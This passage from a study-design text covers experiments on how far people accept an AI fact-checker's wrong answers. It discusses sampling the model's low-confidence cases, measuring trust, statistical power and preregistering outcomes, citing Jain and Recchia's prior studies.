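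Oversampling the model's mistakes saves time but makes the model look less accurate than it is. Studies can instead use cases where the model is unsure, as Jain and colleagues did. Their fact-checker was wrong on nearly 40% of the sentences it was least confident about, so a study using 20 of them would include about eight genuine errors. The results would apply only to such cases, but those are the ones an organization is most likely to send to a person.

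After the last question, people in the two groups with AI would fill in the three-item trust scale, rate their confidence in their own answers, and say whether they had felt free to reject the model's answers. Asking at the end keeps these questions from influencing the decisions. With 200 people in these two groups, the study would very probably detect a correlation of .25 between trust and acceptance.

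Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their main outcome, its exact formula and their rules for excluding participants. The main outcome could be the immediate group's error rate minus the unaided group's, on questions the model got wrong. Other analyses can suggest ideas, but those ideas need their own tests. For example, Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis in which arguments for both sides helped people resist the chatbot's errors. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cutoff that gave nearly the best combined accuracy, then reported the accuracy on the same sentences. They acknowledge this limitation. Testing the cutoff on new sentences would show how much of the gain was due to chance.
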